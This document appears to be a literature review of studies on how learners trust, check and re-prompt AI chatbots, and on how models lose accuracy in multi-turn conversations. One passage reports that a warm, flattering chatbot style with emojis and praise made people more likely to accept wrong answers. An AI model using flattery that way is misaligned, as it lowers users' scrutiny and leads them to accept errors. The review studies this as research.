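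Learners whose feedback always contained an error and learners with accurate feedback both gained significantly more than a control group that received no feedback. The group that received errors also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than the control group. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and so thought harder about the feedback. Repeating the same questions cannot explain the difference, because the control group repeated them too. But feedback that contains an error may also contain several correct steps, which may have helped the learners.

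The group that received errors in half of its feedback showed no statistically significant gain. This could be because occasional errors are harder to spot than constant ones, since learners have less reason to doubt feedback that is often right. However, the groups averaged only 63 people, and a non-significant result does not prove that these learners gained less than the others. Ordinary chatbots make far fewer errors than this on basic mathematics, so their mistakes may be even harder to notice.

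The trial measured trust in answers through learners' ratings of accuracy, which fell as the share of errors rose. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, in line with the problem of checking only for conflicts. Prior knowledge did not significantly change how much they gained. (The published summary contradicts itself on whether learners found the wrong feedback more or less useful, so that result is best ignored.)

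The two studies probably differ because learners saw the error at different points. Feedback usually follows an attempt, so learners in the mathematics trial would have had their own answers to compare it with. In the statistics study, people could ask the chatbot before forming any view.

Learners also do much better when someone asks them directly whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions, two on mechanics and two on electricity and magnetism. The students, who had all taken or were taking a relevant course, judged whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence, without using AI.

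| Problem | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted a wrong solution in 7.9% of cases and rejected a correct one in 21.1%, so they more often trusted the model too little than too much. Someone who rejects a correct answer can also re-prompt unnecessarily, and the model may then replace the correct answer with a wrong one.

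This detection rate is much higher than the one in the statistics study, but the students knew their task was to judge solutions. In ordinary work, a learner has to decide for herself when to check a reply. The study also had a small sample from one institution and included only two wrong solutions.

In Deutsch and Oca's study, students who used AI more often scored lower at judging whether four solutions were correct. The correlation was moderate (−0.36, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The score counted both kinds of mistake, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct answers, so the correlation doesn't show whether frequent users accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more right ones. Students who felt more confident about detecting errors also tended to score lower, but that correlation was weaker and could be due to chance.

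### Warmth, trust and where people check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who could check an answer at any time. They recruited 199 adults online and gave each six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 displayed three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could send it further messages, click a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

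About half of the participants saw the chatbot's answers in a neutral style. The others saw the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. In the researchers' model, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement, so someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

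Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which does harm only when the chatbot is wrong. Warmth did not significantly change participants' accuracy or how often they checked. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained how they decided what to trust, and four of them said it put them off.

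Whether participants checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to visit websites or other AI tools, but more likely to send another message to the chatbot that had given the answer. They also agreed with the chatbot more often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot avoided more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers.

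People who looked things up on more ordinary websites were not clearly more accurate. Yazan and colleagues think that participants often stopped at one source that agreed with the chatbot, which was easy to find because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common online. People who knew AI terms such as "hallucination" tended to be more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they did not tend to check more, so they may have judged what they read more carefully.

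The tendency to go back to the same chatbot is this study's closest measure of trust in repair, but it is a loose one. Participants did not know that an answer was wrong when they sent a second message, and they may have been asking for a source or more detail. Returning to the chatbot was not always a mistake, either, since people were slightly more likely to answer correctly on questions where they sent it more messages than they usually did. The participants, whose average age was 46, were also members of the public answering trivia rather than students learning a subject.

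### Trust that the next reply will be right

The 2025 Auckland programming course offers better evidence because its students knew that the model's code had failed. Pădurean and colleagues had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully and edit it where needed. The software then planted a fault in about 86% of the replies that would otherwise have been correct, so even a perfect prompt would usually produce another failing program, and students generally had to edit the code to finish.

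Many students asked the model to correct its mistakes despite a general warning that it makes them. When the planted fault was in the first reply of a session, 31% of students responded with another prompt. For planted faults later in the session, the share works out to about 59%. Part of this rise must come from selection, since students who repaired the code by hand finished and left, while those who preferred prompting stayed. The logs also don't show whether students re-prompted because they trusted the model to repair the code or because they disliked reading C.

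Their optimism had some basis, since a further prompt immediately fixed about a third of the model's own errors. One student in the 2024 course told Pădurean and colleagues that the model, when shown the failed test, was "mostly able to fix itself with ease". If re-prompting has often worked before, trying it again is a sensible first response to a failure, but it becomes a problem when the learner can't tell that this failure is one that re-prompting won't fix.

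*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of students doing data analysis, describes how partial success can keep a learner trusting the tool. A novice got an error because the program looked for a column called "price". An "Explain Error" button suggested "Price", and the change worked. The novice tried the same procedure on other columns, where it only sometimes worked, and kept pasting in suggestions until unresolved errors piled up and the novice abandoned the task. A more experienced student with the same type of error displayed the first rows of the data, found the actual column name and corrected the code. Another student had the opposite problem and gave up early, after the same button failed to fix a chart. This student seems to have had too little confidence that the error could be fixed, or no idea what else to try.

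An apology from the chatbot may also encourage people to continue. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 American undergraduates over an academic year. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the study, found that apologies were the strongest positive predictor of sustained engagement, while clearly wrong or contradictory replies predicted less of it. But the apologies may not have kept students talking, because ChatGPT usually apologises after a complaint, and a student who bothers to complain probably intends to continue. The chats also date from 2024 or earlier, and continued engagement may reflect persistence or frustration as much as trust.

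*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) examined more directly how people react to corrections, using a chatbot designed for social conversation. Self-correction was the only strategy that fixed the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. Participants took the admission as a sign of honesty and reinterpreted the error as a good-faith mistake, although some did not regain all their earlier trust. The study measured how credible the chatbot seemed after a correction, which is different from whether people expect the next correction to succeed, though it may affect that expectation.

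General surveys of trust provide even less evidence about repair. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 35 students trusted GitHub Copilot more after first using it and 12 trusted it less. After extended use, 28 trusted it more and 26 less. The most common reasons for the initial increase were learning about Copilot's features and seeing it use an existing code base as context, neither of which shows a student whether Copilot can correct its own mistakes.

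Some models deserve this trust more than others. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested how models respond when a user questions an answer. The GPT model tended to keep its answers, including the wrong ones. Claude corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers and kept most of its right ones, while DeepSeek often changed correct answers. A beginner who has learned what to expect from one chatbot may therefore be wrong about another.

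The model's reliability also depends on the question. Before their student survey, Deutsch and Oca put each of 20 mechanics questions to GPT-5.1 100 times, in separate conversations. The model answered 11 correctly every time but never got three right, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts. A student who asked either of those two questions again would get the same wrong answer, and might well take the repetition as confirmation.

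On several questions about electricity and magnetism, the model was right only 30% to 50% of the time. If it were right 40% of the time, a student who asked three times would have a 78% chance of getting the correct answer at least once. In a programming course, she could run a test to identify it. Without a test, she would have several confidently worded answers that conflicted, and she would need to understand the physics to choose between them.

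## What learners change when they re-prompt, and what works

After a failed test, a learner knows the code is wrong but still has to decide what to change in her prompt. To study that decision, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 120 students from three American colleges and universities between March and July 2023. The students had taken one introductory programming course, and each worked on eight problems from a set of 48, adapted mainly from those courses.

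The students saw a function's name and a few inputs with their correct outputs. They described the function in English, and Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, generated the code. Software then ran the code on the examples and highlighted any that failed. A student could revise the description or go on to the next problem, but could not edit the code. Codex received only the latest description, with no conversation history.

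On average, students eventually solved 57% of their problems, and 24% of their attempts produced working code. One student solved a problem on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26. Students did not noticeably improve during the session, since those who saw a problem last did no better on it than those who saw it first.

Some students edited their prompt and got the same program back. This had happened in 70 of the 340 cases where a student gave up on a problem, and Nguyen and colleagues think it often made students give up. They report 104 cases of repeated code, apparently out of 960 (120 students with eight problems each). If the 70 are among those 104, students gave up in 67% of the cases with repeated code and 32% of the others. Hard problems may explain part of that gap, because they probably make both repeated code and giving up more likely.

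In 107 cases a student resubmitted an unchanged prompt, and in 86 of them Codex produced a different function. One student asked, "if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" When the output varies like this, a learner who edits her prompt can't tell whether the new code resulted from her edit or from chance.

### The vocabulary explanation

Many students thought that the model depended on particular words. When Nguyen and colleagues asked how they imagined it worked, 46 described a system that looked for keywords, and 16 of those pictured something like a dictionary that matched words to code. On this view, a prompt fails because it lacks the right technical term. Twenty-one students said they had added programming terms to a prompt that failed. Only four named forgotten terminology as a separate difficulty, but Prather, Denny and colleagues (2024), in *Interactions with Prompt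 Problems*, also quote a student in a first-year Python course who "did not have the vocabulary" to say what the program should do.

One of Nguyen and colleagues' participants had forgotten to say that the function should return something. When the student added this, a return statement appeared in the code, and the student took this as evidence that the model searched for keywords. But the edit also gave the model a missing requirement, which could also explain the change.

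Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, separated the two. They used StudentEval, a public collection of 1,749 prompts that 80 students wrote in the same experiment. In 953 of these prompts, they marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, then replaced the student's term with another that students commonly use, such as "whole numbers" for "integers", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They generated 200 programs from each version with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared how often the programs passed the tests.

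Replacing non-standard terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the success rate. The word "argument" slightly raised it for the larger model, but among about 130 comparisons a few such differences would appear by chance. Some poor terms lowered the success rate. Calling a list a "set" did so because a set is a different type of data in Python. Using "print" in place of "return" did so because a program that prints a number on the screen does not pass it back to the test. In the statistical model for the smaller Llama, using "print" would reduce a prompt's chance of success from 50% to about 5%. But this substitution is hardly stylistic, because it changes which program the prompt describes.

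The experiment changed one concept at a time, so it can't rule out that correcting all the vague terms in a prompt would improve it. Weak vocabulary may also hurt prompts indirectly, because a student who has no words for a list inside another list may leave out the structure of the data.

### The grocery bill

Lucchetti and colleagues then examined the other explanation, that the prompts lacked information. They analysed 303 sequences of prompts, each from one student working on one problem. For each of 33 problems, programming teachers listed the clues, or pieces of information about what the program should do. Most problems had between three and eight. The teachers recorded which clues the first prompt contained and whether each later edit added a clue, deleted one, changed the detail of one or left the information as it was (a "trivial" edit).

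One problem is to write a function that totals a grocery bill from a list of items and a tax rate. Six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 come to 14.43. Adding 7% tax makes 15.4401, and the function must return 15.44 to pass the test. Three of the eight clues are about the input: that it includes a list, how the list is organised, and that it also includes the tax rate. The other five are the program's steps: multiplying each price by its quantity, adding up the items, applying the tax, rounding the result and returning it.

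One student's first prompt explained the calculation but did not mention rounding, so the code failed some of the tests. The student realised from the failed tests what was missing, added a sentence asking for two decimal places, and passed. Most students solved the problem in two attempts by adding this detail.

To compare students, Lucchetti and colleagues drew a graph for each problem. All prompts whose code produced the same test results lead to the same point, and one point stands for success. The graph for the grocery problem had nine other points, each representing a different way of failing. A student's prompts form a path through the graph. The path contains a cycle if a revised prompt leads back to an earlier failure.

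The first prompt from a student labelled S23 had most of the clues but left out the rounding and the multiplication by quantity. The second made a trivial change. The third added detail to a description of the list that was already good enough, and led to a failure S23 had seen before. The fourth added the multiplication, so only the rounding was missing. Many other students succeeded from this point by asking for rounding, but S23 gave up.

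### What happened in the cycles

Across all the problems, students whose final prompt contained every clue usually succeeded, and those who had been through a cycle usually did not.

| Sequence of prompts | Ended in success |
|---|---|
| Final prompt had every clue | 86% |
| Final prompt lacked at least one clue | 40% |
| No cycle | 72% |
| At least one cycle | 30% |
| Cycle longer than three edges | 14% |

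In Lucchetti and colleagues' graph, each re-prompt uses two edges (links), one from the last result to the new prompt and one from that prompt to its result. If they measured cycles the same way, a cycle longer than three edges takes at least two re-prompts.

About 90% of the edits within cycles involved missing clues, yet three-quarters of the edits only reworked existing information. Just over half of these reworking edits were trivial, or about 40% of all edits within cycles.

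Students broke out of a cycle in 44 sequences. They did so by adding detail to an existing clue in 20 sequences, adding a new clue in 13 and making a trivial edit in 7. Lucchetti and colleagues do not break down the other four. Trivial edits made up about 40% of the edits within cycles but only 16% of the edits that broke one, which suggests that they were a poor way to break out.

The 20 escapes through added detail are harder to interpret. Lucchetti and colleagues define adding detail as rewording a clue without removing detail, so some of the 20 edits may have added no detail. Only the 13 students who added a new clue certainly gave the model information it had lacked.

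### Whether rewording causes the failure

Harder problems could produce both cycles and failure, so the link between the two doesn't show that students fail because they reword instead of adding information. Suppose 100 students attempt an easy problem and another 100 attempt a hard one. On the easy problem, 10 students go through a cycle, and 90% succeed whether they do or not. On the hard problem, 60 go through a cycle, and 20% succeed either way. Of the 70 students with a cycle, 21 succeed, or 30%. Of the 130 without one, 89 succeed, or 68%. These figures are close to the real ones, even though cycles have no effect on success in this example.

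Lucchetti and colleagues found longer loops and far more failures on the harder problems. Difficulty was the same for everyone within the grocery problem, and all three students who never solved it got stuck in cycles. But these three may have been weaker programmers who would have struggled however they edited their prompts.

The comparison also favours students who succeed quickly. A student who passes on the second prompt has failed only once and cannot have returned to that failure, so she always counts as having no cycle. A fairer comparison would be between students who had failed the same problem the same number of times.

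The link between clues and success has a similar weakness. The teachers drew up the lists of clues partly by reading successful prompts, so some association was likely from the start. Of the sequences whose final prompt was missing clues, 40% succeeded, although Lucchetti and colleagues write that such prompts "almost always fail". In most of these successes, the prompt contained answers that worked only for the test examples, the function's name revealed the missing fact, or the code happened to work without it.

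A complete prompt can fail too. In one problem, students had to add up the masses of the planets from a table that also included the Sun. One prompt correctly told the model to count an entry only if it was a planet. But the table was called "planets", so the code checked whether each entry was in the table, which was true of every entry, including the Sun. Another student solved the same problem by deleting a remark about capital letters that had misled the model, so removing information can also fix a prompt.

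Among the edits that led directly to success, 28% added detail to an existing clue, 11% were trivial and 4% removed detail. These are shares of the successful edits, not success rates. For example, 11 successful trivial edits would mean a 22% success rate if students tried 50, but only about 2% if they tried 500. Lucchetti and colleagues do not report how many edits of each kind students tried, so these figures do not support their statement that rephrasing without a new clue succeeds less than half the time. The one success rate they do give is for prompts that contained fewer than half of the clues, where adding or removing detail led to success 11% of the time.

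Lucchetti and colleagues changed the words in prompts and measured the effect, but they only observed which edits students chose. The evidence against the vocabulary explanation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the claim that trivial edits keep students stuck. To test that claim, researchers could give a random half of stuck students the missing clue and the other half a better wording of what they had already written.

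### Prompt exercises in other courses

Prather and colleagues saw similar behaviour in August 2023, in a course with several hundred students. Each exercise showed examples of a function's input and output, and students had to write a prompt that would produce the function. The tool used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and again sent each prompt without history. Students submitted 2,939 usable prompts across six exercises.

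Prather and colleagues examined the students who submitted at least 16 prompts for one exercise, most of whom did not succeed. These students commonly changed a few words each time, and their prompts stayed about the same length. One student sent 30 prompts for a function that counts zeros, mostly trying different names for the function, then gave up.

Another exercise required a function that replaces letters with similar-looking digits, so that "STEAK" becomes "5734K". One student sent 14 versions of the same general sentence, then noticed the missing case and added that T becomes 7. The 17th prompt passed. The student kept experimenting and changed "similar" to "identical". This version failed even with the rule about T, perhaps because few letters look identical to a digit, or perhaps by chance.

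One student succeeded on the 13th prompt after changing only the example word in it. The student then sent 13 more prompts of the same kind, many of them exact copies of the successful one, and they all failed. Chance certainly helped the 13th prompt succeed, so a single success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit was good.

### Refining a request in a chat

In a chat, a learner can add a clue in a short message without rewriting her prompt. In *Promptly*, Denny, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues (2023) observed how 36 computer science graduate students at Auckland used ChatGPT for one task in April 2023. The students saw a picture of a square grid of numbers before and after a change, and had to get ChatGPT to write code that swapped the grid's top-left and bottom-right quarters. Fifteen shared their conversations. Many began with an incomplete request and then corrected it message by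 message. Some pasted failed tests into the chat without comment.

In the conversation that Denny and colleagues print, the student first asks for the top and bottom halves of the grid to change places, and then for the left and right halves. The fourth message describes the task correctly, and ChatGPT replies with code that makes the right swap, at least for a grid with an even number of rows. The student then apologises for being unclear and replaces the correct description with one that, read literally, swaps the top-left quarter with the bottom-left one. The transcript does not show why, but the code may have failed a test for a reason unrelated to the description, such as a grid with an odd number of rows.

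These were graduate students, so even people with programming experience had this problem. Denny and colleagues concluded that students need explicit practice writing one thorough prompt and checking the code against the tests.

Larger studies with a later chat model support the finding about omissions but complicate the link with effort. Pădurean and colleagues counted the mistakes in failed first prompts from the 2024 C course at Auckland, where students used GPT-4o mini. The mistakes were mostly missing details, and their number had almost no relation to how many messages a student then sent. The correlations for the six problems ranged from −0.02 to 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

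This doesn't contradict the StudentEval results, because Lucchetti and colleagues related the clues in the last prompt to success, whereas Pădurean and colleagues related the mistakes in the first prompt to the length of the conversation. One chat message can supply several missing facts. The Auckland count also included details the model didn't need, such as the names of the inputs, so five harmless omissions may take a student less effort than one serious one.

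The strategies students reported were no better at predicting success. In the C course, only writing code into the prompt was significantly related to the number of harder problems students solved. The relation was weak, and only 12 students reported doing this. The number solved is also a poor measure of how well a strategy works, since students needed to solve only one for credit.

One student in that course found it useful to send the same prompt repeatedly. The code was different each time, and the student could tell from the differences which part of the description the model was missing. In a log, though, this would look like the least productive kind of re-prompting.

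Giacaman and colleagues found little rewording in their Copilot exercises, where students wrote comments in a file to tell the tool what code to produce. Comparing successive submissions from 2023 to 2026, they classed only 4.4% of the comments as revised versions of earlier ones. Nearly half were unchanged, and most of the rest were new. Many students wrote afterwards that their main effort had gone into checking the code. But the exercises were easy enough for almost everyone to finish, and the researchers could not see revisions made between submissions, so they would have missed short loops of re-prompting.

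### What later studies have repeated

Several studies have found that failed prompts tend to leave out necessary information. The studies cover Python and C, older models and GPT-4o mini, and people with very different amounts of experience. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) found that professional developers' requests also often failed to say exactly what should change, where or why. About 7% of the requests were identical repeats of an earlier one. The researchers built a tool that rewrote prompts without further input from the developer, and it improved about 27% of the unsatisfactory results.

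The long runs of prompts that Prather and colleagues found support the idea that learners habitually change a few words at a time. Rahe and Maalej found a related cycle in Hamburg, where learners submitted wrong answers and requested new code, but they did not record whether each new request added a clue.

None of these later studies listed the clues in every prompt or mapped each student's path through the test results, so the contrasts between 86% and 40%, and between 72% and 30%, rest on one dataset from students using Codex in 2023. The later studies also didn't repeat the word substitutions on messages from a real chat, where earlier code and replies also affect the result.

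The exact figures would probably differ today. A current model may well round a grocery bill to two decimal places without being told, so leaving out that clue would no longer matter. But another StudentEval problem asks for the names of the five best students with a grade of at least 80, and no model can work out the limit of five unless the prompt mentions it or the model also receives the examples.

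### Rewording the prompt or editing the code

The students in the StudentEval data could only re-prompt. Pădurean, Gotovos and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks*, studied 355 students in an introductory Python course at Auckland who could also edit the code. GPT-4o mini generated the code, and students could run either the generated or the edited version against hidden tests.

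In one session a student had to write a function that sorts part of a list. The first program had the wrong name, which the student corrected by hand. It still failed, because it sorted the list but did not return it. The student sent a new prompt that explained the sorting at greater length but did not mention returning the list, and the new code failed for the same reason. The student then went back to editing and, after three rounds of changing and running the code, added one line that returned the list, after which the program passed.

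The prompt had expanded on a clue the model had already used correctly, while the edit supplied the missing one. Asking the model to return the list would probably have worked just as well. The student needed to know what was missing, and several quick runs of the code may have helped reveal it.

Students in the course typically used a prompt to get a first version, ran it and edited it only after it failed. A typical edit changed a single line, and few further messages followed. Editing was more common on harder problems, rising from 16% of sessions on the basic problems to 28% on the most complex. However, only the basic problems were compulsory, so students chose whether to attempt the harder ones.

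When asked which combination of prompting and editing they found most effective, 45% of the students who answered chose an equal mix, 25% chose mostly prompting, and 23% chose mostly editing. Some said they used prompts for speed and made small corrections themselves.

Students with higher marks in the course's supervised programming tests edited the code less often, in about 10% of their sessions on the basic problems compared with 22% for the other students. They also needed fewer messages. The percentages count all sessions, including those in which the first program worked, and strong students probably had fewer failures to repair, so the difference does not show that they prefer to re-prompt when code fails. Pădurean and colleagues suggest that these students wrote better prompts from the start, but did not examine the prompts.

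As in the later C course at Auckland, students chose when to edit, so the study cannot show whether editing works better than prompting. Pădurean and colleagues note that a randomised study could settle this by giving only some students the option to edit.

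## How the model's own replies can prolong the loop

The students who wrote prompts for Codex got stuck even though the model received only their latest description, not its own failed code. In an ordinary chat, the failed code stays in the conversation history, so a wrong reply can influence the next one even after the learner has improved her request.

### How a wrong guess survives

Suppose the learner with three marks and an absence replies "still wrong, fix it" to the program that counts the absence as zero. The model then receives her complaint, its own program and her original request, which did not mention the absence. The program describes the task in more detail than either of her messages, and nothing in the conversation marks the division by four as a guess.

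The easiest reply for the model to generate is a revised version of the same program. The revision might round the average or check for an empty list, but it may well still divide by four. If it does, then after a second complaint the conversation contains two programs that divide by four and no message about absences. If the learner now works out the cause and writes "leave out absent students", her instruction conflicts with every program the model has written so far. A current model will very probably still get a program this short right, but in a longer one the old assumption can remain in a part that the model doesn't revise.

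Repeated repairs can also change code that worked. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) planted small faults in correct programs and told models to make only minimal corrections. GPT-5.1-Codex's programs passed the tests in 76% of cases, but only about 40% of its edits were necessary. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most precise model, 72% of edits were necessary. Repeated attempts raised the pass rate but not the share of necessary edits. A learner who compares two versions to find the fault will therefore see many unrelated changes.

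### Tasks revealed piece by piece

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when they receive a task gradually. They used 600 tasks, which involved writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solving maths word problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They split each task into short pieces, the first of which gave the overall goal. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

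In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model told only that he makes 20 an hour and wants 60 could easily answer three hours. When the next message mentions the melting, the model has to replace that answer, which is still in the conversation history.

All 15 models did worse when they received the task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all in one. Their scores were lower by an average of 39%, so a score of 80 would fall to about 49. The rewording of the task explains little of this drop, because models that received the same pieces as a list in a single message kept 95% of their original score.

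Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Two learners who type nearly the same messages could therefore get very different results.

Unlike a stuck beginner, these simulated users supplied a new fact in each message, and by the end the model had everything it needed. A learner who keeps writing "it is wrong" supplies nothing new, so the model may fail because a fact is missing, regardless of its earlier replies. The simulated users are more like the Auckland graduate students who began with an incomplete request and corrected it message by message.

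The drop could be larger or smaller with real learners. Laban and colleagues expect it to be larger, because real people also misunderstand terms, get frustrated and leave facts out altogether. But a learner with a failed test can tell the model that its answer is wrong, whereas the simulated user went on to the next piece.

### What causes the drop

Laban and colleagues mainly blame premature answers. In the coding and maths conversations, models averaged 30.9 points when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Answers also grew longer as the conversation went on, which suggests that models built on their earlier attempts instead of starting again. But the timing wasn't random, so models may have answered too early on problems that were harder for other reasons, such as a misleading first piece.

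In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on how earlier replies distract the model. They gave models maths problems in pieces and replaced the earlier replies with a placeholder, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some conversations where the replies were left in, flawed reasoning carried over from message to message until the model answered that the problem was impossible. The chatbot had sent a similar message to the Hamburg student who concluded that the exercise had no solution.

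The researchers also examined 729 replies that GPT-5.2 generated in 150 real conversations. A second model judged that 14.3% of them wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply. Thirty of those replies reused incorrect code. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of analysis and then for code that used a different method, but the new code kept a setting from the first method.

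Huang and colleagues retested 96 cases with the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in all of them. Length alone is therefore an unlikely cause. However, this result was almost inevitable, since a model can't reuse code that is no longer there. Earlier replies can also be useful. In the real conversations, removing all of them made the answers slightly worse, while replacing each with a one-sentence summary often improved the answers.

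Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using Laban and colleagues' tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". The model then generated a new final answer. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069 with "Acknowledged" and 0.068 with filler as long as the original replies, so again the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

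Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where gradual disclosure had clearly hurt the result. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score, though more than half of all the replacements changed nothing. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a single bad reply often ruins a conversation, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and had selected conversations that went badly. If each replacement had a 15% chance of helping by luck alone, about 62% of the conversations would still contain at least one that helped.

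Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that models misinterpret what a particular user means because training has fitted them to an average user. For example, a model may treat a user's next message as approval of its last answer when the user was dissatisfied. To test this, they added a second model, a "mediator", that rewrote the conversation as one complete request for the first model.

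The mediator raised GPT-5.2's average score on four kinds of task from 48.5 to 72.6, still below the score of just over 90 it achieved when it received the full task at once. For GPT-4o mini, the mediator raised the score from 53.6 to 73.9, while a tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised it only to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had the facts but misinterpreted how the user wanted to apply them.

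Their test does not separate misunderstanding from distraction, though. The answering model received only the rewritten request, without its own earlier replies. The mediator even had a rule to ignore what the AI had said. The gain could come from the clearer request, the removal of the earlier replies or both.

Laban and colleagues' data show that, for GPT-4o at least, the scattered request and the leftover conversation history both did harm. On four of the tasks, the model scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in a single message and 59.1 when it received them gradually. When the user revealed them gradually and then repeated them all in a final message, it scored 76.6. Restating the request therefore recovered about 18 of the 32 lost points. The earlier exchange accounts for roughly the other 14, since the final message contained the same facts as the single message.

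Length may matter more in very long conversations. *FronTalk* (2026) tests models on building web pages through a series of requests, in conversations that can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Cutting the token limit from 30,000 to 10,000 raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 42.0 to 47.8, still far below the 76.1 it reached with a single request.

### What newer models show

Current models handle details that arrive late better, at least on short problems. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and other recent models on conversations where the user added or corrected details, or moved on from a related task. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy in percent. Each type of change happened twice, so the last column covers six changes.

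| Task | Full request at once | Details added | Details corrected | Task changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Searching for information | 65.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Repairing software | 86.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |

For a beginner, the columns on added and corrected details matter most. If she finds the missing fact and types it into the same chat, a model like GPT-5.5 will usually use it correctly in a short maths problem. She can rely on this less in a long search, where adding details late lowered the score by 19 points. Small differences in the table mean little, especially for software repair, where the test had only 50 tasks and the apparent gain from corrections is two tasks.

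Changing tasks caused more trouble in maths and database queries. A learner who uses one long chat for a whole worksheet changes tasks all the time. When Tack and colleagues restated the full current request at every step, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after a change of task rose from 65% to 75%, still below the original 80%.

Studies of similar models can disagree widely. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's score fell from 94.5 to 69.6 when they revealed maths problems one piece at a time. Tack and colleagues used problems from the same collection, and the score of the slightly older GPT-5.1 fell only from 98 to 97 when users added details. But those users added details at only two later points, and the models may also have had different settings for how long they reason before answering. Neither drop is a reliable estimate for a learner's own chat.

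Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, asked ten models questions that required facts from several documents, with a search system supplying documents at each step. When the search query was the user's whole side of the conversation, answer quality was an average of 11.7% lower if the clues arrived gradually than if they came in a single message. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points out of 100, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model overall, lost 5.4. However, the variation between Gemma's runs nearly doubled, so its small average loss does not guarantee that a particular conversation will go well.

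Training can also reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that closed 75% to 100% of the gap on maths problems, although the smallest model tested became somewhat worse at answering complete requests.

### When to start again

If earlier replies do harm, a learner may do better to discard the conversation than to continue it. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to calculate when. They gave 18 models a set of short Python problems called HumanEval. Each model had six attempts per problem, one to write the program and five to debug it. They then fitted a curve to the effectiveness of successive attempts:

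E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of debugging attempts, E₀ is the effectiveness at the start, and e is about 2.718. The decay rate λ (lambda) says how quickly debugging loses its effect. To find the number of attempts after which a model has lost θ percent of its initial effectiveness, they rearranged the formula:

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, λ was 1.1142, so 33% of its initial effectiveness remains after one debugging attempt and 11% after two. The model has lost 80% after ln(100 / 20) / 1.1142 = 1.44 attempts, which Adnan and Kuhn round up, starting again after two. For Qwen2.5-Coder, with a λ of 0.4624, the same calculation gives 3.48, which rounds up to four attempts.

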